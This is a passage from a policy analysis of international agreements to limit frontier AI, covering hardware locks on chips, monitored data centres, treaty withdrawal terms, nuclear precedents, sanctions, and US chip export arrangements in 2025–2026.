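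New firmware is only as secure as the chip it runs on, and physical attacks can make some chips accept unapproved firmware. An owner with many identical chips can ruin some while looking for a method that works. Licences on today's chips would probably stop a company that wanted to avoid trouble with its supplier, but they offer much weaker protection against a government that has left the agreement and has months to work on the chips.

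### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Running a finished model requires far less communication between groups of chips, because each group can hold its own copy and exchange only text with the outside world. A provider can therefore supply chips that are useful for running models but poor at large-scale training.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the model's answers but not the constant corrections that chips must exchange during training. A group of 128 H100s would be large enough to run Kimi K3, which needs at least 35. Working alone at half its peak speed, the group would take about six months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training in the MIRI draft. A cluster of 10,000 H100s,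 all joined by fast connections, would need a little over two days.

There are two ways to impose the limit. Inspectors can install slow network equipment and check that nobody replaces it, which Scher and Thiergart think would take only minor changes to existing technology. Or the chips can be designed to communicate only with others in their group, which is harder to build but would still work after the inspectors left.

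The equipment is cheap, but the recipient gives up a lot. A country that wanted chips to train models in its own languages might be able to adapt an existing model on 128 of them, but it couldn't train a large one from scratch in a reasonable time. Some states would see this limit as proof that the provider wanted customers and not partners.

A departing state can buy faster cables if the limit depends on slow ones, but it would have to defeat the chips' security to remove a limit built into them. Better methods of distributed training, which spreads the work across distant groups of chips, weaken both kinds of limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods could let several clusters of about 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. Petrie and colleagues add that a developer could train several smaller models separately and combine them into one system, although they expect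 this to work less well than a single large model.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Location checks, licences and limits on linking chips each enforce one fixed rule. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are meant to enforce many rules and accept new ones as AI changes. A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small extra chip that sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can inspect the data going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and detects attempts to open it.

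If an agreement limited training to 10²⁴ operations, each guarantee processor would count the operations its AI chip contributed and attach a signed receipt to the result. When chips combined their work, their guarantee processors would add up the receipts. The recipient could then prove that training a model had taken fewer than 10²⁴ operations without revealing the exact number, the training data or the model's design. The processors could also enforce the limit by blocking any step that would exceed it.

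Changing the rules would require signatures from agreed parties, such as a few major states and a bloc representing smaller ones. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could avoid a new rule by refusing to install it. If the parties couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. Chips without valid rules would either lock or allow only basic uses, such as work on small clusters or with models the parties had already judged safe.

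If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses inside it. Petrie and Aarne explain that an agreement that only checks past behaviour does not need to destroy the chip, because inspectors only have to see the damage later. A rule about future behaviour has to hold after the inspectors leave, so the chip must become useless before an attacker can free it.

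FlexHEGs are the least ready of these mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. A provider that wanted the hardware only on its exports would not have to wait for older chips to become obsolete, since it decides which chips to ship. It could also attach guarantee processors to existing chips, though separate parts are easier for an attacker to disconnect. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of these add-on processors in under two years.

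The enclosure's price is uncertain, but Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the idea. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, so 5% would add roughly $16 million. That is cheap compared with stationing guards and inspectors at a site for years, provided the enclosure works.

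Nobody can yet be confident that it would work against a government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that physical defences are harder to verify than software and that existing ones may not be good enough. The most serious danger is a design flaw that can be exploited through software, because an attacker could unlock every chip at once instead of opening them one by one.

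### Whether locks make an agreement more stable

Two rival powers that equip their chips with flexHEGs could use them only to verify each other's behaviour, but either side could then leave suddenly and start a forbidden training run the same day. Building the rules into the chips would make sudden exit much harder, because a state could not change the rules on its own chips without the other parties' signatures. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without guarantee processors, but the others would have time to react. A recipient without such factories would not have even this gradual way out.

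*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement would probably be more stable with verification alone than with rules built into hardware. It accepts that such rules prevent sudden exit, but the locks could fail on one side only.

The argument uses a simple model. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, and if it doesn't, the side that defects first wins with probability w. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

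U × (1 − p) × w < 1

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and winning is worth one and a half times as much as the agreement, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, that chance must be below 56%.

If an agreement relies on verification alone, a betrayed state can respond as soon as it notices, because its chips are unlocked too. The first defector's chance of winning therefore stays close to a half. If the hardware enforces the rules, a state might secretly find a way to free its own chips while its rival's remain locked. It could also refuse to sign new rules for the rival. Its chance of winning might then rise well above the threshold, and fear of this could keep states from joining.

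Rules built into hardware would be safer than verification alone if a few hours of forbidden computing were enough to gain a decisive advantage, because detecting the breach quickly would not help. In 2025 the designers did not think such a quick advantage was plausible. Verification alone also leaves both sides with large unlocked clusters, so a collapse of the agreement could start a faster and more dangerous race. In the model, this extra danger makes defection less attractive but worsens the outcome if someone defects anyway.

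The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Governments would usually prefer defeat to catastrophe, so they fear the race less than the model assumes.

The case for relying on verification alone is also weaker when a strong provider shares chips with a small state, because the provider can lock the chips it exports and leave its own unlocked. If the recipient removes the locks, the provider can respond immediately and still has far more computing power. The locks therefore delay the recipient without limiting the provider's response. But the recipient has to accept restrictions that the provider does not, and it may want shared control of the licence keys before it agrees.

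### Gathering chips in monitored sites

MIRI doubts that present chips can be controlled remotely. In notes to a version of its draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until engineers fix these flaws, it says, inspectors should either watch the chips on site continuously or make sure they stay switched off. The October 2025 attacks on server processors support MIRI's doubts.

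MIRI would therefore gather almost all AI chips in declared sites. According to its notes on If Anyone Builds It, this wouldn't require governments to take ownership. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Gathering the chips would also make it easier for other states to destroy them if a member kept breaking the treaty.

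The plan depends on finding the chips first. MIRI expects data centres with 100,000 H100s to be hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and thinks intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Outside intelligence services might therefore miss a cluster in the earlier example of a country with 1,000 chips. But a provider that supplied the chips knows how many it delivered and can ask to see them.

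The flexHEG designers and MIRI differ mainly in what they would allow before the technology matures. MIRI cites an estimate that mechanisms able to resist capable states would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available in months, and it would accept remote monitoring once the technology was mature. The flexHEG designers admit that their early versions may have to compromise on security. As with encrypted weights, imperfect mechanisms may be enough to protect a lead but not to enforce a ban.

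Another weakness of monitored sites, especially for benefit sharing, is that inspectors can report that a government is expelling them but can't remove 10,000 chips when they go. If the site is on the recipient's soil, the other members get a warning, but monitoring doesn't change how long the state needs for a forbidden run. If the site is in a third country, the recipient can't seize the chips, but it also doesn't get the independence it wanted from them. Until locks improve, a provider can't give a state full possession of powerful chips and still be sure it can stop them from running.

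### Ten thousand chips a year after exit

Suppose a recipient owns 10,000 H100s that run at half speed, and its government leaves the agreement. In one case the chips are unlocked. In the other they need licences that last 90 days, the provider renewed all of them the day before the government left, and the recipient can't bypass the locks. The table ignores hardware failures.

| | Unlocked | 90-day licences |
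|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 2.3 days | 2.3 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | 7.7 months | Never |
| Operations in the first year | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips working after one year | 10,000 | None |

Under a looser agreement that set its limit at 10²⁶ operations, the unlocked cluster could break the limit, while the licensed cluster would fall short of it. The licences also protect against later improvements in training methods, because the licensed cluster would be useless by the anniversary of exit. If methods became three to six times as efficient during that year, the owner of the unlocked cluster could start a new run on the anniversary and, in 39 to 78 days, match what 10²⁶ operations would have achieved on the day of exit.

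The licences hardly help under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, because the licensed cluster could perform 38 times that many in its last 90 days. Licences would have to last no more than about two days to keep the cluster under the limit, and any internet failure longer than that would then stop the country's AI services.

The provider can do better by combining mechanisms. If the chips could also communicate only in groups of 128, each group would get through about 5 × 10²³ operations before its licences expired. A group could still take about 18 days to pass the draft's lower cap of 10²³ operations, which applies to further training of older models. To prevent that, either the licences would have to forbid training altogether or the guarantee processors would have to count operations.

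Staggered renewals also help at no extra cost, because a government could otherwise wait for a renewal before announcing its exit. If licences for about 110 chips expired each day, the licences would have an average of 45 days left whenever the government left, and the total would fall to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

All this assumes that the locks hold. If engineers instead started unlocking ten chips a week when the last licence expired, 90 days after exit, they would have about 390 working chips a year after exit. If they used each chip as soon as it was unlocked, they would pass 10²⁴ operations about nine months after exit. Even locks that hold on more than 95% of the chips are therefore not enough for a strict agreement, unless other members intervene before then.

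Imperfect locks can still change a government's decision to leave. In the earlier example, staying was worth 80, and leaving with slow-ageing chips was worth 85.2, of which 55.2 came from the chips. If the chips stopped after 90 days, they would be worth only about 2, and leaving would be worth 32. A government that thought it had an even chance of breaking the locks would value leaving at about 59, so it would stay. The locks are therefore much better at deterring a state that wants the chips for everyday use than one that wants them for a single forbidden run.

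### What recent chip deals require

Unlike states that join the agreements discussed here, today's buyers of exported chips have not promised to limit their AI development. The United States sets conditions on its exports mainly to keep chips and technology away from China and other unauthorised users.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and had to meet security and reporting requirements. On 10 July 2026 the department further eased export controls for the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the country's status as a major defence partner as one reason.

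Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE's government and approved companies could now get advanced chips without individual licences. Those companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI that operate there. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the exemption covers only recipients that the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved by name. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the upgrade also reflects the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology.

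The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The general controls on forbidden uses and users still apply to approved companies. The expiry date works like a 270-day licence, except that it applies to shipments. If the approval lapsed, G42 would need a licence for its next chips, but the chips it already had would keep running, so the arrangement gives the United States the most leverage over a buyer that is still expanding.

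A wider American programme promotes exports of complete AI packages. The government now calls it American SI Exports, after "super intelligence", its new name for AI. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, which get priority in export reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Applications for particular export deals were due to open on 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Buyers benefit from a faster review before delivery, so it gives the government no hold over the chips afterwards. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had already urged the government to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

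Pax Silica is an American-led coalition to secure the supply chains for AI. Fifteen countries had signed its founding declaration by June 2026. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that this declaration aims to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. According to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026), it provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. For now, a member that broke its commitments would mainly risk its standing with the others and its place in future projects.

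Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) argues that a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, cloud services and models will face high switching costs for decades. If so, a departing state could keep every chip and still find it expensive to leave. But the argument is untested, and programmers can easily replace one AI model with another, which suggests that some of these costs are lower than they look.

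The proposed Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring a hardware-enabled mechanism by law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them. A location signal would qualify, but so would a periodic audit of the building. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need not be random, so owners might have time to hide what they were doing.

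The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures on chip exports. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. One of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China had objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

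The clause Rehman quotes requires chips to reveal diversion, but it doesn't require them to stop working. Under such a law, the United States might learn that a buyer had moved its chips to a forbidden country and could refuse to sell that buyer more. The check would not flag a buyer that kept its chips at the approved address and used them to train a model forbidden by a separate agreement.

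## Exit terms, return of assets and penalties

Hardware locks can't yet withstand a government that controls the building they are in, so an agreement has to rely partly on the duties it places on a departing state and on how the other members will respond if that state ignores them. Most treaties require little more than a few months' notice of withdrawal, but the MIRI draft requires much more.

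### The withdrawal article in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Under Article XV, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording comes from older arms control treaties. Each government judges for itself whether events are extraordinary, so the condition requires little more than that it give a reason.

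The state must give twelve months' notice. It remains a member during that time, so the limits on training and the inspections still apply.

A departing state must also help the remaining members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. Nobody could certify this as worded, because inspectors can't rule out hidden copies of a model or remove what engineers have learned. A certificate could accurately cover the state's large-scale hardware, but little else.

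The most demanding clause requires the state to hand over every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. This applies regardless of who paid for them. A country that received 1,000 chips as a benefit and bought another 9,000 itself would lose all 10,000, and the article does not provide for compensation. Getting a government to allow the removal is the hard part. The physical work is easy, since 1,000 H100s fill about 125 standard servers, which a few lorries could take away.

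Article XII allows "protective actions" against any state, including members and those that have left, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must state publicly what they are targeting and when they will stop.

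A state that refuses to give up its chips during the notice period breaks the treaty, and the executive council can call for sanctions or recommend protective action. The draft provides no milder way to remove the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. They also mention stronger measures that they left out. For example, the United States and China could each install a switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters, or members could keep important data centres in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

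Other articles prepare for exit before any member gives notice. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip factories than about chips, because a country could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection and then leave with years of production ahead of it. Their draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, bases approval of each equipment sale on how likely the buyer is to divert the equipment or withdraw. The later draft also allows a cap on yearly chip production, so that no member can stockpile chips for a quick breakout. These measures are probably more reliable than the duty to remove chips, because they don't need the help of a government that is already leaving.

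Critics doubt that governments would sign such a treaty. A president would have to persuade politicians and business leaders to permanently give up a source of power, and they might suspect a rival of using the treaty to slow their country down. The drafters reply that governments would consider the treaty only if some leaders were already very worried about superintelligence. Members would then be keeping AI chips away from outsiders, so a hesitant state could get chips only by joining and accepting supervision. One drafter also admits having little confidence in the exact withdrawal terms and expects a lot of negotiation over them.

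The reply works for a mid-sized country facing a coalition that controls the chip supply, but not for the first two signatories, because nobody could yet shut them out.

### What nuclear law asks of a departing state

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member leave over extraordinary events if it gives the other members and the Security Council three months' notice. The article doesn't require the departing state to return or dismantle anything.

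Only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It had already expelled the inspectors. At Yongbyon it had a reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium, and about 8,000 used fuel rods that held enough plutonium for several bombs. It first tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

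The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test, three years and nine months after its second notice of withdrawal. In 2009 the Council demanded that North Korea "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal". North Korea has not done so, and many states still don't recognise the withdrawal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites analysts who think North Korea keeps a possible return to the treaty as a bargaining chip.

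In September 2009 the Council tried to close some of these gaps with Resolution 1887, whose full text appears in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). It made three changes that concern departing states:

- The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
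- It encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to demand their nuclear material and equipment back if the recipient leaves its inspection agreement or breaks it. The right would extend to any plutonium or enriched uranium that the recipient had produced with them.
- It urged suppliers to require that inspections of those items continue even after the recipient ends its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

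The second and third changes become binding only when a supplier writes them into a contract. *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* (Harvey, 2009) reports that at the same meeting Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, warned that several states had mastered uranium enrichment or plutonium separation and could build weapons "in a short time" if they left the NPT.

Sanctions are the only one of these terms that has really been tested in a withdrawal, and they came late and failed to bring North Korea back into the NPT. No state has left the treaty since the resolution, so nobody knows whether a supplier could get its equipment returned. A right to reclaim equipment would have achieved little in 2003, because North Korea had built the Yongbyon reactor itself. Inspections can continue after a withdrawal only if the government lets the inspectors in.

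An AI provider could copy the return clause, and chips are easier to return than used nuclear fuel. But the recipient could return every chip and still keep any model it trained on them, which is the equivalent of the plutonium.

### Notice and breakout time

The notice period should be long enough for the other members to detect what the departing state is doing, decide on a response and carry it out before the state can do what the agreement forbids. Breakout time, which is how long the state needs to finish the forbidden activity once it starts in earnest, gives them some extra time.

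Suppose the country with 1,000 H100s gives notice on 1 January 2028 and secretly decides to keep its chips. By 15 February inspectors are sure that it isn't preparing to hand them over. The other members argue until 15 April about what to do, and their pressure doesn't stop the chips from running until 15 August. The country could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI limit, in about 23 days.

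| What the country does | Run starts | Run ends | Others stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for three months | 1 April 2028 | 24 April 2028 | 15 August 2028 |
| Waits for four months | 1 May 2028 | 24 May 2028 | 15 August 2028 |
| Waits for twelve months | 1 January 2029 | 24 January 2029 | 15 August 2028 |
| Starts on the day it gives notice | 1 January 2028 | 24 January 2028 | 15 August 2028 |

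Only the longest of these three notice periods protects the other states. In the last row, no notice period would help. A notice period restrains only a government that keeps its promise to wait. If a government breaks that promise, the other states are protected only if its breakout time alone is longer than the time they need to detect the breakout, decide and respond. Taking the chips away would lengthen breakout time from weeks to years, which is why the MIRI draft calls for removing them during the notice period.

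Seven and a half months may be optimistic, given how long the Security Council took to act on North Korea. To save time, the MIRI draft requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but it sets no deadline for the governments that would have to impose sanctions.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest large AI data centre so far took around four months to build, so a longer notice period could hold members back while the outsider finished. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty,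 at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau studied.

This argument is about leading states that want to keep their lead. A country with 1,000 borrowed chips has no lead to defend, so an agreement could give leading states a shorter notice period than recipients get. That would reflect their different positions, but many recipients would see it as another rule that favours the powerful.

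A notice period that is long enough at signing may also become too short. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two powers pause AI development but keep adding chips. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the two powers hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a violation would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

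In the paper's main example, the agreement is worth its inspection costs to both powers until month 18.9. That point comes at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, and at month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much. These dates rest on assumptions about how much the two governments value winning and cooperating, so they show only how much the restart delay and inspection costs matter. The agreement stops being worthwhile because the stock of chips grows, so capping chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would keep it worthwhile for longer.

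The same example shows that a little inspection may be enough to deter a violation. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time, which would be far too often for an agreement meant to prevent a single dangerous training run.

### Staged delivery and deposits

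A provider can deliver the benefits in stages, as some foreign investors did, without any other government's agreement. It only has to hold back the next shipment, although its own chip companies may press it to deliver. The recipient is the main obstacle because it bears most of the risk.

The 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea delivered its benefits in stages. North Korea froze its nuclear work at Yongbyon in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern reactors. An international consortium was to deliver the main nuclear parts only after inspectors had accounted for North Korea's earlier plutonium production. In late 2002 the consortium stopped the oil because of American evidence that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, and within weeks North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It never got the reactors, so staging limited what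 it could take away but didn't keep it in the treaty. The reactors were years behind schedule by then, so the promise of them may have given North Korea little reason to stay.

The recipient could instead pay a deposit to a third party, such as the central bank of a neutral country, and forfeit it by leaving with the chips. A deposit is harder to evade than a fine because the state has already handed over the money. But it deters leaving less than its size suggests if the third party keeps it for as long as the state remains a member. A state that stays then never gets the deposit back, so a state that leaves gives up only the future interest.

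In the earlier example of chips that lose 5% of their value a year, staying was worth 80 and leaving 85.2. A deposit of 15 at 4% interest would earn 0.6 a year, worth 5.4 in total to a member that stays. That would be just enough to keep the state in the agreement, but 15 is almost two years of its net gain from membership, and many poorer countries couldn't raise that much. The provider could lend them the money or set aside part of their benefits, which would amount to staged delivery again.

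The holder could also refund the deposit when the last chip left the country. This would reward a government that left the agreement for unrelated reasons and was willing to return the chips. The deposit would persuade a government that wanted to keep the chips only if it exceeded what they are worth to that government, which is 55.2 in the example.

Someone must decide when a state has forfeited its deposit, and the holder must pay out even if the state objects. This can work in disputes about money. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the American hostage crisis, $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets went into a Dutch-held account, from which a tribunal's awards to American claimants were paid. But that account existed to settle old claims, so it is little evidence of whether a deposit would keep a government in a security treaty. A government that wanted a decisive military advantage would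 probably accept losing the money.

### Sanctions that return automatically

New UN sanctions require a Security Council vote, where any of the five permanent members can veto them, so a departing state that has the support of a permanent member may never face them.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto could not block the return of earlier UN sanctions. If any participant complained that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a single participant with a veto could bring the sanctions back.

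The complaining state had to be a participant, however. The United States left the deal in 2018, and when it tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, most of the Council held that it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic rule can stop a veto from blocking sanctions, but enforcement still depends on each government's willingness to inspect ships and freeze bank accounts.

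The effect on Iran has not been encouraging. Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. John reported that in September 2026 Iranian lawmakers were trying to speed up a bill to leave the NPT, and many argued that staying would "bring nothing but losses" (*Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Press TV reported that a senior member of parliament questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). RIA Novosti reported that by 23 November parliament had several withdrawal bills ready and was waiting for a decision from the country's leadership (*Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

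Iran was still a member at that point, perhaps partly because it feared further attacks. But a state that has already suffered sanctions and air strikes has less to lose by leaving. The one-off penalty in the stay-or-leave condition has the same weakness. An AI agreement should therefore reserve some penalties for withdrawal rather than use them all on earlier violations.

### Losing supply and trade

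Members could also agree that if a state leaves, all of them will stop supplying it on the same day. Few governments would have to act to cut off its supply of AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

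How well a trade cut-off works depends on what the departing state wants to buy. It would need equipment from several countries to build an advanced chip factory, so one refusal might be enough to stop it, but it could get finished chips from a single willing seller. If three countries could sell them and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refused would be only 73%. China's growing chip industry makes a willing seller more likely unless China is a member. The cut-off also acts slowly, because the state's existing chips keep running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining trade limits with the withdrawal of computing licences, which would stop existing chips as long as the state could not bypass their hardware locks.

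If the agreement permanently barred members from trading with non-members, a departing state would lose its supplies automatically, without a vote to punish it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the MIRI draft both include such a rule for AI chips. The MIRI rule also covers chipmaking equipment, and members would track sales of other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

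The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It bans trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and practically every country has joined. The trade ban probably helped, but so did funding for poorer members and affordable substitutes. A country shut out of the best AI chips has no equally good substitute, which makes exclusion more harmful to it but also gives it a stronger reason to look for another supplier.

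The United States came close to testing this with chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its AI diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy nothing. The large middle group could receive most shipments but not those needed for very large clusters. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule might create the rival, China-centred supply chain it was meant to prevent, because countries such as India and Malaysia had planned their AI industries around American chips. The government dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody learned whether the limits would have held.

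A trade limit lasts longer than a one-off penalty and, unlike the penalty, needs no new decision when a state leaves. But it costs members sales every year, and their companies will keep asking for exceptions.

### Whether harsh terms keep states from joining

A government that signs today doesn't know what its successors will want. Finke argues that this uncertainty matters especially for AI, because a state's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other areas. He also argues that states will prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. If they feel trapped, they may refuse to sign or break the rules while remaining members.

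The stay-or-leave example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose a state would keep nothing after leaving, and each year there is a 15% chance that its costs rise permanently from 2 to 12, perhaps because a neighbour starts a military AI programme. Once costs have risen, staying is worth −20 and leaving is worth 30. Never joining is also worth 30. When the state signs, membership is worth 51.3 if it can leave freely but only 22.6 if it can never leave, in which case it won't sign.

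An exit penalty falls between these cases. The state would accept a penalty of up to about 37 when it signs, but keeping it in the agreement after its costs had risen would require a penalty of at least 50. No penalty this state would accept is therefore large enough to stop it from leaving at that point.

If trade limits cut the outside option from 3 a year to 1, never joining is worth only 10, and the state would sign even an agreement it could never leave. The MIRI draft relies on this effect when it denies chips to outsiders. States that join under such pressure may feel little loyalty to the agreement and would have good reason to build up other suppliers while they were members.

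An agreement could also leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke would prefer this if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no such clause only if all the members consent, the members meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state may also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up with the leading members might count as such a change. A state could therefore still try to leave without a clause, but it would have no fixed notice period and no agreed duties to carry out as it left.

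Another option, used in trade treaties, is to let a government facing a domestic crisis suspend one promise without abandoning the whole treaty. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country may temporarily raise tariffs to protect an industry from a surge in imports, but it may have to compensate its trading partners. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer lasting, provided that governments must give something up to use them.

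An AI agreement that protects a lead could let a member exceed its training limit for a year in return for giving up that year's chip deliveries. Under a ban this would be dangerous, because a single exception might be the training run that the ban exists to prevent. A draft from If Anyone Builds It instead allows supervised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but only if two thirds of the executive council agree in advance.

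*The Manhattan Trap* argues that harsh penalties may be unnecessary. If leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered everyone, each would prefer restraint as long as the others showed it too, and the prospect of war might be enforcement enough. Scholefield and colleagues, however, cite research that found treaties more effective when they include enforcement. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is more convincing for the great powers than for a recipient that simply wants to keep its chips for hospitals and tax offices, because that recipient's government may not think it is racing anyone.

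For recipients, the best compromise is probably to be strict about returning assets and lenient about leaving. A duty to return supplied chips takes nothing from a member that stays, and it removes the value that made leaving attractive in the example. If the state could otherwise leave freely, membership would still be worth 51.3 to it at signing. The duty should cover what the provider supplied but not chips the state bought itself, at least under an agreement that only protects a lead. It should also lapse if the provider broke its promises first.

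## Protecting recipients against being cut off

A provider that can withdraw benefits from a state that breaks the agreement can also withdraw them from one that complies. Often the threat of withdrawal will be enough to win concessions unrelated to AI safety. For example, a country that runs its tax office on rented computing power will feel pressure to agree if the provider asks for its vote at the United Nations or a lease on a naval base.

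Dennis and colleagues point out that a recipient that wants to shape its own technology will see such pressure as a serious flaw in benefit sharing, while a provider that shares to gain influence may see it as the main purpose. Recipients therefore can't count on the provider to offer safeguards and will have to bargain for them.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that "sharing" is the right word, because benefit-sharing may reproduce dependence. They compare it to foreign aid as a form of soft power, but think it could change the world order more, because fewer middle-sized countries can supply AI than can give aid. An aid recipient that dislikes one donor's terms can often find another donor, but a country seeking AI mostly has to choose between the United States and China.

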